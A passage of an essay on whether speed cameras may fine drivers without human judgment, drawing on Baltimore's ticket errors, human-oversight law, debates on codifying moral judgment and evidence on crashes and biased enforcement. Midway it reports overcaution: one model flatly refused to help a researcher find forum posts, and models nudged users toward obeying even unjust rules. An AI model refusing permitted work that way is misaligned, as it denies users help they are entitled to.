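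Reporters at the *Sun* found errors that the official reviewers had missed. They built a database of more than 1.6 million tickets and contacted drivers through social media, according to IRE, an organisation of investigative journalists. Luke Broadwater, one of the reporters, told IRE that he would never have expected to find such errors "just by going out and measuring". Officers could have taken the same measurements, but a sworn statement was enough to issue a ticket.

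### Why reviewers approve what they should question

Broadwater guessed that the police reviewers "probably just assumed" the readings would be accurate. This is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. People don't have to be lazy or stupid to do this, because trusting a device that is nearly always right is a sensible habit. The habit does harm only in the rare cases when the device is wrong, but those are the cases the reviewer is there to catch.

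The habit may also explain some of the difference between the two schemes. A reviewer in Queensland rejects nineteen out of twenty photographs, so she is used to rejecting them. If Baltimore's officers believed the city's error rate, they expected only one bad ticket in 400 and had little reason to study each one closely. The volume must have made careful review harder, since 700,000 tickets a year is about 1,900 a day, or more than five hours of work at ten seconds each. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two schemes differ in many other ways, including whether the reviewer can see the offence at all.

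Lawmakers tend to treat human review as a safeguard without asking whether it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. By oversight he means human judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. Green argues that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the belief that somebody is checking makes governments feel safe adopting faulty tools, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes to the junior official who was supposed to catch them.

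Baltimore fits this description fairly well. When journalists asked about the ticket for the stationary car, Xerox responded with a reassuring description of its two-step review, although that review had not stopped the ticket.

Reviewers in Queensland do overrule the software, which is harder to reconcile with Green's first claim. The likely reason is that his main examples are predictions. A judge can't check a risk score by looking at the defendant, but a reviewer can check for a phone by looking at the driver's hand in the photo. If that is the reason, human oversight works better the more the reviewer can see of the disputed fact, and a radar reading is more like a risk score than a photo of a driver holding a phone.

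The Queensland figures don't prove that the reviewers are accurate either. They show how often reviewers said no, but some of the 114,000 approvals may have been mistakes. The transport department runs weekly audits to check that the software's results match human assessments, but that comparison can't reveal errors the humans and the software share.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a human and a machine working together raise problems of their own, which need their own regulation. Lawmakers, they say, often miss this and fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". When lawmakers notice that a machine lacks an ability humans have, they add a human.

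A speed camera scheme can easily require a human officer without giving the officer a chance to use human judgement. The law may require an officer because people can recognise an emergency and a radar set can't. But if the officer sees only a photograph of the car, and the woman in labour on the back seat isn't visible in it, the officer can't recognise the emergency either.

Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system, rather than just add a human to the process. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that any promised human oversight works, then submit this justification for public review and approval. An agency could easily test the oversight of speed cameras by slipping photographs of stationary cars into the officers' queue and counting how many they reject. If the officers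 reject nearly all of them, their review is worth having for that kind of error. If they don't, the agency learns this before it fines people like Doty.

Some failures would remain even if that test were met. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways such arrangements go wrong, finds that the failures are often outside the human's control. It warns against "scapegoating" the person in the loop, a point it makes about UK and EU law in particular. An officer who approves a wrong speed because the photograph gave no sign of the error has not been careless, since nobody could have caught it from the evidence she had.

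### What drivers hope for from an officer

People who want a human involved may want someone they can talk to, rather than someone in an office looking at photographs. Wells (2008), in *Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop*, studied how British drivers felt about speed cameras. She read online forums, held focus groups with 29 drivers, some of whom had convictions, and sat in on 20 sessions of a speed awareness course. Many of the drivers complained that the cameras were too impartial and too consistent. They wanted to talk to a police officer who could consider the circumstances and decide whether a fine was warranted.

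That is a serious objection to cameras, and putting an officer in a back office doesn't address it. However, twenty-nine drivers and some forum posts can't show how common the view is, since people who write about speed enforcement online are presumably angrier about it than most. Wells does explain the complaint well. The drivers assumed that an officer would judge how dangerous their driving was and charge only those who posed a serious danger.

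Real officers may disappoint drivers who want a human to judge them. Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Camera or cop*, interviewed 26 Queensland police officers about catching drivers who use phones. The officers asked drivers for their reasons. One driver claimed that his wife's mother had just died, but when the officer asked for her name and the hospital, he gave up and told the officer to write the ticket. A photograph doesn't allow this kind of questioning, which can just as well save a truthful driver from a ticket.

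But several of the officers also said they never let anyone off with a warning for phone use. One explained that the police manual treats phones, seatbelts and speeding as matters of life and death, for which officers shouldn't give warnings. Others used more discretion, for example with a driver checking a map in stationary traffic. So if a driver would rather face an officer than a camera, the chance of leniency depends on the officer.

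Truelove and colleagues also surveyed 292 drivers. Each imagined receiving a fine for using a phone, once from a police officer and once from a camera, and rated both from 1 to 5. For fairness, the police averaged 4.12 and the camera 3.87. The researchers measured such gaps with Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The gap was 0.22 for fairness, 0.30 for listening, 0.34 for respect and 0.32 for politeness. Drivers also had somewhat more confidence in the police (0.30).

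These drivers slightly preferred the police, but they still gave the cameras a fairness score well above the middle of the scale. Their ratings of "voice", the chance to put their side of the story, did not differ significantly between the two, even though the British drivers missed having that chance and the Queensland officers thought cameras took it away. The sample had more women than men and included psychology students who took part for course credit. Only three of the 292 had ever received a camera fine for phone use, so nearly everyone was guessing how a camera fine would feel.

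A bigger problem with using this survey to test step 2 is that it compares meeting an officer at the roadside with getting a letter, which gives drivers little chance to be heard. Humans also approve Queensland's camera fines, so the comparison can't show what drivers think about a machine making the decision. To find that out, researchers would have to describe the same fine and the same letter to all participants, and tell only half of them that a person had checked the photograph.

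Some of what drivers miss may have little to do with whether a human or a machine decides. Truelove and colleagues cite an experiment in which some Queensland drivers caught by speed cameras received, along with their fine, a letter written to treat them with respect and explain the purpose of enforcement. Drivers over 25 who got the letter were 11% less likely to commit another speeding offence in the following year than those who got only the fine. The cameras worked the same way for both groups. The result suggests that an authority can treat people better without adding another human to the process, although reoffending is not a direct measure of whether drivers felt fairly treated.

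Green cites studies from outside traffic enforcement in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by humans, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Drivers' unease may therefore be more than nostalgia for human police officers. But people's dislike of such treatment doesn't settle whether it wrongs them.

### Hidden cameras, revenue and other people's speeding

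A driver who calls cameras unfair might mean that nobody considered her case, that the city wants her money, that the camera was behind a hedge, or that the limit on that road is absurd. To tell these complaints apart, we can imagine a police officer with a speed gun in the camera's place. If the officer hid behind the same hedge, enforced the same limit and raised money for the same budget, most of the complaints would remain. Only the complaint that nobody considered her case has much to do with step 2.

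In *How visibility and alerts shape speed enforcement legitimacy*, Truelove and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) asked 1,168 Australian drivers about visible and hidden speed cameras. On a scale from 1 to 4, drivers rated the fairness of outcomes at 2.78 for visible cameras and 2.50 for hidden ones (d = 0.34). The gap in perceived effectiveness was much larger (d = 0.75). Both kinds of camera are equally automatic, so the absence of a human can't explain either gap.

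Hiding a camera seems to affect fairness ratings at least as much as using a camera instead of a police officer, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions, scales and offences. Drivers were also asked about speed cameras in general: whether the rules and procedures were fair to everyone, and whether unfair decisions could be corrected. Their average rating was 2.38, slightly below the middle of the scale, so this survey doesn't support an advocate of step 2 who claims that the public is content with cameras.

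The evidence on money is weaker. Some officers in *Camera or cop* worried that drivers would see phone cameras as revenue-raising, but the drivers in the survey rated the motives behind police fines and camera fines about the same. If people do suspect that fines are meant to raise money, they apparently suspect this of both kinds.

*Getting around and getting on* (Wells, 2015), a review of how people resist law enforcement technology, offers a less flattering explanation of the hostility to speed cameras. Many drivers supported cameras that caught other people driving dangerously and objected only when the cameras threatened them, and a few firebombed cameras. In the studies the review cites, between 79% and 99% of drivers admitted to speeding at least occasionally. About a third in one British study were "manipulators", who slowed down for the camera and sped up afterwards.

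Wells contrasts speed cameras with cameras that read number plates and check them against police databases. Those cameras also watch motorists automatically, yet British drivers have objected to them much less. She attributes this partly to the authorities presenting them as a tool against uninsured drivers, drug dealers and terrorists, groups that ordinary motorists don't identify with. If people objected mainly to machines, they should have objected to both. But the comparison is imperfect because a database match often leads to a police officer stopping the car, so the driver meets a human before anything further happens, as drivers in the focus groups said they wanted.

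A self-interested objection can still be correct. A defendant who demands a fair trial usually hopes to be acquitted, but he is entitled to a fair trial anyway. Self-interest does, however, make complaints about speed cameras poor evidence of a general belief that machines should not decide such things. A driver may want discretion for himself and strict enforcement for other drivers, which is not really a position on delegation.

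### Why public acceptance would not settle the matter

If a perfect survey found that nine in ten drivers were happy to receive fines that no human had seen, it would support the second half of step 2 but would not establish step 3, that such fining is permissible. People can accept a practice that is wrong, as whole societies did with child labour in factories.

Acceptance can also rest on a mistake. A Baltimore driver who paid her $40 in 2012 may have believed that 0.25 per cent of tickets were wrong and that a police officer had confirmed her speed. The audit cast doubt on the first belief, and whether the second was true depended on what the officer could see. If she accepted the fine, she did so under the scheme as she understood it. Some other drivers seem to accept a fine but pay only because they have worked out that a morning in court would cost them more than $40.

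Most drivers get no fine in a given year, so a majority can accept a system whose mistakes fall on other people. If 70,000 people in Baltimore paid fines they did not owe, the rest of the city's acceptance of the cameras did not justify those fines.

The same reasoning applies to objections to cameras. If drivers prefer an officer because they hope he will let them off, that doesn't make cameras wrong, just as people's wish to pay less tax doesn't make taxation wrong. An authority may have good reasons not to give drivers what they want.

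Acceptance still matters to the argument in one way. The challenge in step 5 is only about consistency, so it applies to anyone who already accepts camera fines, whether or not they are right to. Someone who rejects the cameras can ignore it. To persuade that person, a defender of delegation needs a moral argument for step 3, which can't come from a survey.

To fit the evidence from these schemes, step 2 needs to be something like "a speed camera's measurement, together with a rule that humans wrote, largely determines whether a particular person pays." A human may have to approve the fine, but often can't verify the speed from the photograph and doesn't have to consider the driver's reasons. Many drivers would mildly prefer to deal with an officer, but it is unclear how many care whether a human approved a fine that arrives in the post.

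The argument that society already lets machines punish drivers fits old-fashioned radar better than newer AI cameras, such as those that detect phone use. In Queensland, people reject the great majority of the software's flags, so humans still do much of the deciding.

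## Whether a fixed rule can settle the case

An obvious answer to the challenge in step 5 is that applying a speed limit takes no wisdom. Someone deciding whether to release a prisoner or take a child from its parents, however, has to weigh facts that no instrument measures. On this view, people may delegate a harmful decision to a machine only if a rule settles it without judgment.

The proposal separates decisions that machines may make from those they may not, roughly as most people would want. But it fails if some speeding cases need judgment too, or if a rule can settle a decision that nobody should hand to a machine.

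### "50 km/h" and "drive with reasonable care"

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. With a rule, such as "Do not exceed 50 km/h", the lawmaker decides in advance which fact matters, and whoever applies the rule only has to check whether the driver went faster than that. A standard, such as "Drive with reasonable care", states what the lawmaker cares about but leaves someone else to decide later what that required of a particular driver on a particular road.

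A rule is easy to apply and predict, but it catches some harmless drivers and misses some dangerous ones. Someone doing 56 on a dry, empty road at five in the morning breaks the limit, while someone doing 48 past a school in thick fog does not, though she is far more likely to kill somebody. A good judge applying the standard would distinguish between these drivers, but drivers couldn't be sure beforehand how to comply with it, and another judge might disagree.

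A decision is codifiable if someone can state it completely as rules that need no further judgment to apply. Speeding looks codifiable partly because radar can measure speed, but mostly because lawmakers chose not to make the penalty depend on harder questions. Under strict liability and a fixed scale of penalties, courts don't have to decide what the driver knew or intended, or how much punishment the driver deserves. If lawmakers had tied the fine to the danger each driver caused, speeding would be about as hard to codify as careless driving.

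The 52 student programmers showed that even a speed limit leaves gaps, such as how many offences to count. A lawmaker can fill these gaps by adding detail to the rule. Cases in which the finished rule gives a clear but wrong answer are harder to deal with.

### The argument that nobody can write morality down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, give two objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The first concerns whether moral judgment can be codified. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a commentary on their paper, sets it out as follows.

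1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

To conclude that a machine may not make some decision, one must also assume that the decision requires moral judgment from whoever or whatever makes it. Purves and his co-authors base this assumption, in the case of war, on just war theory, which they read as requiring combatants to be capable of acting on moral reasons. Whether issuing a speeding fine requires moral judgment is the question in dispute here.

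The argument for premise 1 is that engineers program computers with step-by-step instructions. Purves and colleagues cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

They spend more effort on premise 2. In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued, following Aristotle, that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He thought any code, however subtle, would run into cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment works by general principles at all. Others accept principles but think that applying them already requires judgment, in which case nobody could build judgment out of principles.

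*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* states the thesis more exactly, as the claim that the relationship between moral and nonmoral properties cannot be fully spelled out. This means that no list of speeds, distances, weather conditions and pulse rates would establish in every case whether a driver did wrong. The paper defends this claim against the common practice in medical ethics of "specifying" general principles, or adding detail until they give an answer.

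Premise 2 is plausible, but the evidence for it is that the codes people have written so far keep producing bad results, which doesn't prove that every possible code would. Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that engineers could never overcome, and critics replied that theirs still depends on two claims that might be false. Purves and his co-authors answer that the claims, if true, are true of every possible machine. That is correct, but it is not much help to a government that has to decide whether to permit a machine while the claims remain unproven.

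The argument also allows that a machine without moral judgment could get better results than a person who has it. *Should we stop killer robots?* describes a soldier with sound judgment who picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine that picks one only 5% of the time. Purves and his co-authors use their second objection, that machines can't act for the right reasons, to resist the conclusion that the machine is preferable.

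Even if both premises are true, they don't yet count against speed cameras, because a code that doesn't cover all of morality may still cover speeding. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, points out that nobody who works in a justice system has to master all of morality. Someone who gathers evidence doesn't need to know how to pick a jury, and a machine likewise needs only enough moral competence for its own job. A speed camera's job is very narrow, but whether a fixed rule can cover it depends on how the rule handles unusual drivers.

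### Machines that learn from cases

Premise 1 assumes that a programmer has to state the principles a machine will use. *Should we stop killer robots?* objected to this at the time, because in machine learning the programmer supplies a statistical method and the machine infers its own principles from many sample cases. MacIntosh likewise suggests training a machine to copy people's unsystematic moral reactions.

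Suppose a traffic authority has kept 50,000 old appeals, each with the driver's letter and the prosecutor's decision. A model trained on them might learn to predict which excuses prosecutors accept, even if no prosecutor could state the criteria. If it predicted well, it would have learned something that was not written down as a rule.

Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, would not accept that a model trained on old appeals exercises judgment. They argue that practical wisdom, as Aristotle describes it, is based neither on rules nor on generalisations. The model replaces a written generalisation with an unwritten one, whereas a wise official could see what matters in a letter unlike any of the 50,000. But their argument is about what wisdom is, and a machine without wisdom might still reach the wise official's decision nearly every time. A driver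 who only wants the right decision has no reason to require wisdom as well.

The claim that machines can't do this has become harder to defend since 2015. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, writes that until about 2022 he mostly considered the technical field of machine ethics a waste of time. He now thinks that language models are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". He accepts something close to premise 2, since he says that nobody can write rules for all the situations AI agents will face, any more than they can for people. But he in effect rejects premise 1, because he concludes that the systems must learn to recognise reasons for themselves.

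Lazar bases his comparison partly on conversations with the models, and he admits that his group has mostly studied whether the models recognise reasons, not whether they act on them. In a separate paper, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, including Lazar, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, so recognising reasons is only part of it.

The group found that the models tend to push the people they advise towards obeying rules, even when the rules are absurd, unjust or illegitimate. Lazar recalls that when he was looking for forum posts by people who wanted to get around such rules, OpenAI's Codex flatly refused to help. Anthropic's Claude was reluctant but explained why, and dropped its objections after he answered them. An authority that used such a model to excuse deserving drivers might find it stricter than its officers, although deciding an appeal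 is a different task from advising a user.

Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, describes a trilemma for people who try to program ethics, in which the machine interprets moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. An appeals machine could go wrong in each of these ways. If it excuses speeding only when someone would otherwise have died, it fines the father whose daughter would have lost a leg. If it excuses anyone with a good reason, it may let off people who were late for a flight. If it learns from past decisions, it may treat two nearly identical letters differently because of their wording.

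Some philosophers hope to combine fixed limits with learned judgment. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes a system of language models in which fixed constraints restrict the arguments the system may consider, not the actions it may take. In traffic appeals, a constraint might exclude arguments based on the driver's nationality and let the system weigh the rest. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, denies that AI has practical judgment but argues that transformers, the design behind current language models, provide a functional equivalent because they let a system take morally important facts into account.

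If any of this works, machines can decide some cases that can't be reduced to fixed rules. This makes no difference to the speed camera, because it only applies a threshold. A trained appeals system would also lack one advantage of the speed limit, which is that a driver can read it on the sign before deciding how fast to go.

### Two drivers with good reasons

A man is having a heart attack at three in the morning, and his wife drives him to a hospital six kilometres away at 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The trip takes four and a half minutes instead of a little over seven, and a fixed camera photographs her on the way.

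Whether she did the right thing depends on how much those two minutes and forty-two seconds improved her husband's chances, whether an ambulance would have been quicker, how empty the streets were and how well she could drive in that state. Most people would probably excuse her, but someone who lives on that road might reasonably think she put strangers at risk for very little benefit.

The second driver is doing 50 when he sees in his mirror that a lorry behind him can't stop. He accelerates to 68 for two seconds, gets clear of it and passes a camera. He has no time to deliberate. His case is morally easier than hers because he broke the limit to prevent a crash, which is the limit's purpose, whereas she traded some road safety for something else.

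Hartzog and colleagues use similar examples, a rush to hospital and a driver swerving round an obstruction, to illustrate the necessity defence. Many criminal laws allow this defence to a person who broke the law to avoid a more serious harm than the law is meant to prevent. The defence is a standard because somebody has to judge which harm was more serious. If a legal system allows it for speeding, the rule decides only the ordinary cases, and the standard decides the few in which a driver claims an emergency.

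The two cases also differ in what a machine could detect. An engineer could write an exception for the lorry in terms of distance and closing speed, and a radar set covering both vehicles could apply it. The exception for the heart attack is easy to state (no fine for a driver taking a dying person to hospital), but no roadside instrument can detect that the passenger is dying. Philosophers who debate codifiability mostly ask whether anyone could state the right rule. For speed cameras, the more common obstacle is that they can't detect the facts the rule depends on.

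MacIntosh noticed something similar in computing generally. In 2016 a program could easily check a tax payment once somebody had entered the figures, but had great trouble recognising the signature on a cheque. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a better camera would still record only the outside of a car in the dark.

### Exceptions, excuses and appeals

Lawmakers who want to spare these drivers could write exceptions into the rule, have a human consider excuses before anyone has to pay, or let drivers raise a defence afterwards.

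Written exceptions work best when they depend on something officials can look up. An exemption for ambulances is easy to automate because the vehicle register could record which vehicles are ambulances. An exemption for private cars carrying dying passengers would need words like "life-threatening" and "no quicker alternative", and applying them would require the judgment that the rule was meant to avoid. The list of exceptions would also probably never be complete. Hartzog and his co-authors quote the complaint in Plato's *Statesman* that law cannot lay down what is best for everyone because people and their circumstances differ too much.

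If a person considers drivers' excuses before a penalty is issued, the rule doesn't have to foresee them. According to *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of human oversight in European law, officials' discretion brings proportionality and common sense to legal decisions, prevents gross miscarriages of justice and lets people feel heard. But a photograph doesn't show why the driver was speeding, so the officer would have to ask.

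Suppose a scheme issues a million fines a year, and one fined driver in 10,000, or 100 drivers, had a real emergency. To find them beforehand, officials would have to question a million people. If the officials waited for complaints and 6% of drivers complained, roughly the Dutch rate, they would read 60,000 letters. The driver is also the person best placed to produce the hospital record. Allowing a defence after the fine therefore takes far less work than the other remedies, but it helps only those who use it. A woman who finds the notice in her post a week after her husband's funeral may simply pay. Hartzog and his co-authors warn that automated systems can leave a person with only their spare time to contest the decisions of an efficient government.

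One compromise is to send drivers a notice before deciding whether to fine them, with a box to tick for an emergency and a request for evidence. Officials would read only the cases with a ticked box, which would keep costs down. Some drivers would lie, and officials would need authority to excuse people for reasons the form didn't list.

All these remedies leave the camera to handle ordinary cases and a person, or at least a different procedure, to handle the rest. This makes the simple rule tolerable. If the scheme allowed no defence, it would fine the woman and the man with the lorry behind him, and it would be harder to justify even though it was more completely codified.

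Legislatures could still turn the proposed difference into law by allowing offices to automate a decision only where officials have no discretion over it. Such a law would prevent the Dutch fine from being automated as long as the officer has the power to drop a case. But parliament could abolish that power. It could also allow parole decisions to be automated by basing them only on the number of earlier convictions. The test would then permit automation because parliament had removed officials' discretion, even if the decision still required judgment.

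### How strictly to enforce a law

MacIntosh thinks that anyone committed to the rule of law should want to automate both the writing and the enforcement of laws as far as possible. In his view, the purpose of the rule of law is for people to live under principles that benefit everyone impartially. Human officials have biases, get tired and lose their nerve. Fallible people would also design the machines, but they could take their time and have colleagues and interest groups check their work, rather than making decisions at the roadside in front of an angry driver.

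MacIntosh recognises that this may depend on a mistaken picture of law. Some people see law as clear rules that officials apply literally, while others see it as a continuing argument about inherently ambiguous rules. He replies that some areas, such as parking enforcement and income tax, are clear on either view. He also thinks the unclear areas may be easier to automate than lawyers suppose. In his example, a human interviewer rates a defendant's remorse from one to ten, and a program gives lighter sentences for higher scores. He suspects that people might come to find this good enough, though it sounds crude, because law and morality already leave a good deal of latitude in sentencing.

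The sentencing example automates only the easier half of the task, because a human still judges the remorse. MacIntosh also concedes that knowing what law is includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and he doubts that some further law always permits this. A machine that obeyed the law blindly would therefore not fully understand it. His argument seems to support automating ordinary fines but leaving drivers who claim an emergency, like the hospital driver, to someone who can recognise a justified offence, until machines can do that too.

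Hartzog and his co-authors presume the opposite, that some inefficiency and human unpredictability should survive automation. They point to the unwritten expectation of leniency behind many laws, and argue that a free society needs laws that people can break, citing Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who broke laws they considered unjust. They would even allow people some ways of evading surveillance. They think people resist a faceless device more readily than an officer, and describe activists in Germany who made a game of destroying surveillance cameras.

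Civil disobedience is a good reason not to make a law against demonstrations impossible to break, but it has little to do with speed limits, which protesters rarely break on principle. The argument from leniency applies better, but it confuses two kinds of leniency. An authority can miss many offences, or it can notice them and excuse some. Patrols that miss most speeders are about as likely to miss a drunk man racing his friend as a woman driving to hospital. If lawmakers set a fine assuming that the police would catch few offenders, they can lower it or raise the tolerance once cameras catch more. To excuse the right people, somebody has to look at their reasons, so the second kind of leniency is the one worth preserving.

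Another advantage of human enforcement is that police officers can report when a law isn't working. MacIntosh partly acknowledges this when he compares officers who do so to data that test a theory. An officer who stops five nurses hurrying to the same hospital in one week may tell someone that the bus timetable doesn't fit their shifts. A camera would produce five fines, and nobody would notice the pattern unless the nurses appealed and the same official read their letters. An authority that automates enforcement needs another way to learn where its rule goes wrong.

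### Each case on its own merits

A driver might accept that the authority has a good rule, a long list of exceptions and a well-trained appeals model, and still complain that nobody looked at *her* case. She is asking for what Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it.

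If he is right, learning from examples doesn't help. The model trained on 50,000 appeals might excuse the hospital driver because prosecutors excused most people who wrote similar letters. She would get the right result, but because of how other people's cases were decided. A written exception has the same defect, since the lawmaker was thinking of a class of drivers that happens to include her.

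Human officials may not do any better. A prosecutor who has read appeals for twenty years can hardly avoid thinking of earlier ones, and drivers would have a grievance if she ignored them, because two people with the same excuse expect the same answer. Individual justice conflicts with consistency, and no legal system gives up either completely. Someone who agrees with Binns could reply that a human can at least notice when a case is unlike the others and set the comparison aside.

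A fixed tariff also rules out individual justice, whoever applies it. A police officer who has to fine every driver caught at 60 the same €95 doesn't judge those drivers on their merits any more than a camera does. Few people object to fixed fines, late fees or tax penalties, though anyone who thinks that every harmful decision must do individual justice should. It seems more plausible that only some decisions call for it. A sentence for manslaughter depends on what the person did and why, but most drivers seem content with a tariff for ordinary speeding as long as someone will listen to an unusual excuse.

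### What follows if a rule is complete

A landlord could program a computer to lock out any tenant whose rent is one day late. The rule is clear, covers every case, and depends only on facts the computer can check. It is also cruel, and would be just as cruel if the landlord changed the locks himself. The fact that a decision can be written as a complete rule is therefore not enough to justify delegating it, because the rule may be bad. It shows only that a machine can reproduce what the people who wrote the rule decided.

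A written rule is still worth having, because the people subject to it can read it and campaign against it before it harms them, and a court can check whether the machine followed it. The people who write the rule also know what they are delegating to the machine. They still exercise the judgment that McDowell thought indispensable, but they do so earlier, when they decide which cases to treat alike. They can do this fairly well for speeding, since most speeding cases are alike in the respects that matter to a small fine. Parole cases differ in ways that matter to the decision, and a parole rule that ignored the differences between prisoners would be complete only because it left out most of what a good decision depends on.

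Codifiability doesn't seem necessary for delegation either. If Lazar is right about language models, an authority might one day have good reason to trust a system whose criteria nobody can write down, though it would give up the advantages of a published rule. Speeding fines are not fully codifiable either, wherever the law allows a defence of necessity. If delegation required a rule that settled every case, it would exclude speed cameras as well as parole decisions by computer, so the objector could not use that requirement to distinguish the two.

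A weaker condition would require that a rule settle nearly every case correctly and that someone be able to correct the remaining errors before they do much damage. A speeding fine can meet this condition if the driver can object before paying. But the condition then depends on how often the scheme gets a case wrong and how badly the mistake harms the person affected, not really on whether a rule exists.

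## Whether machines treat people more accurately and fairly than officers

A driver fined by mistake probably won't care whether the error came from a faulty radar set or a tired police officer. If she had to choose between them in advance, she would want the one that makes fewer mistakes. This argument for delegation doesn't depend on a theory of moral judgment. If a machine decides more accurately and with less bias than the people who would otherwise decide, those affected seem to have no grounds for complaint.

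### A right to the better decision

Huq (2020) gives one of the main statements of this argument in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He asks whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state grants them a benefit or coerces them. According to *The right to human decision*, authorities with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some version of this right.

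Huq finds no support for a general right to a human decision in accuracy, in people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, in the kind of reasoning the state owes them, or in wider effects such as the balance of power between governments and citizens. On accuracy, he points out that American courts have never promised everyone a correct decision, only a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases. An interest in accuracy is then an interest in a low error rate. Where a machine has the lower rate, insisting on a human would work against the people the right is meant to protect. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that relying on a machine's forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who offended again from 20% to 10%, but adds that critics doubt whether anybody can predict violence by particular individuals.

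Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would require the state's tools to meet proper technical standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese, another law professor, sums this up as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. In Baltimore, where human reviewers failed to catch a ticket issued to a stationary car, such a right would have entitled drivers to working radar.

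But Huq was writing about machine learning, which mostly makes predictions, whereas a speed camera measures speed. He also says machines shouldn't make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments. A speeding fine is a normative decision, so this would seem to rule out automatic fines. He could reply that lawmakers have already made the moral judgment and left the machine only a question of fact. But then his argument would apply only to the measurement, because greater accuracy can't show that the fine itself is deserved.

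Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that machines would decide better because humans decide badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A radar reading involves hardly any, so their objection applies more to parole than to speeding. Their criticism is still useful here, because evidence that officers are biased doesn't show that cameras are any better.

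### Fewer crashes near cameras

The usual case for speed cameras is that they save lives. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence. Near the cameras, crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. All the studies found a benefit, but they differed so much, and many were so weak, that the reviewers declined to give an overall figure. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties*, had found 14 observational studies and no randomised trials.

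The lack of randomised trials matters because authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes. Suppose a junction averages four serious crashes a year, has eight one year by chance, and is then given a camera. The next year it will probably have about four again, even if the camera has no effect. Researchers who simply compared the two years would credit the camera with a 50% reduction. They can correct for this by comparing the junction with similar ones that had an equally bad year but got no camera.

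More recent summaries are more likely to put a number on the effect of cameras. College of Policing's *Speed cameras*, based on a review of 51 studies, reports 21% fewer severe or fatal collisions than at sites without cameras, and 52% fewer vehicles over the limit. SWOV's *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?* also gives a 21% reduction in collisions, probably from the same analysis, and a 56% reduction for average-speed checks, which time a car between two points. The effect depends on the road. *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions* reports that injury collisions in Barcelona fell by 27% over two years, but that cameras on arterial roads had no effect.

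Later research has not overturned these findings. *Real-Time Urban Traffic Monitoring System Based on Edge Computing* cites a recent review of 94 studies in which cameras reliably reduced speeds, by amounts that varied with the road and the camera's placement. Li and Kockelman (2025) reviewed ways of slowing traffic without rebuilding roads, including police patrols, and found that cameras did the most to reduce speeds and protect people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

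A fall of about a fifth in serious crashes is a strong reason to have speed cameras. It is weaker evidence that they treat drivers better than officers do, since most of these studies compare having a camera with having none. The benefit also goes mostly to people other than the drivers who are fined. Suppose an authority secretly fined some innocent drivers to make everyone think the cameras caught more speeding than they did. Even if this reduced crashes, the innocent drivers would still have a legitimate complaint. Supporting the better-decision argument therefore requires evidence about how machines and officers treat the people they fine.

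### What officers do with drivers at the same speed

Police records are a poor source for such evidence because they cover only the drivers whom officers chose to stop. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses data from the ride-hailing company Lyft on 222,838 drivers in Florida, including those never stopped. The researchers calculated each driver's speed from the distance between phone locations ten seconds apart, and matched the drivers to police citations. They estimated race with models that used names, profile pictures and home areas, among other things.

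Among Lyft drivers, those from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The absolute gap is small, at most about one extra citation in 28 years of full-time driving, partly because Lyft drivers rarely go far over the limit.

Aggarwal and colleagues found no evidence that differences in accidents or reoffending explained the gap, and concluded that officers were acting on animus against minorities. They inferred this motive by ruling out other explanations, so it is less well established than the gap. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute suggests in its summary that speed cameras could reduce such selective enforcement, but warns that the results may not hold for other drivers or states.

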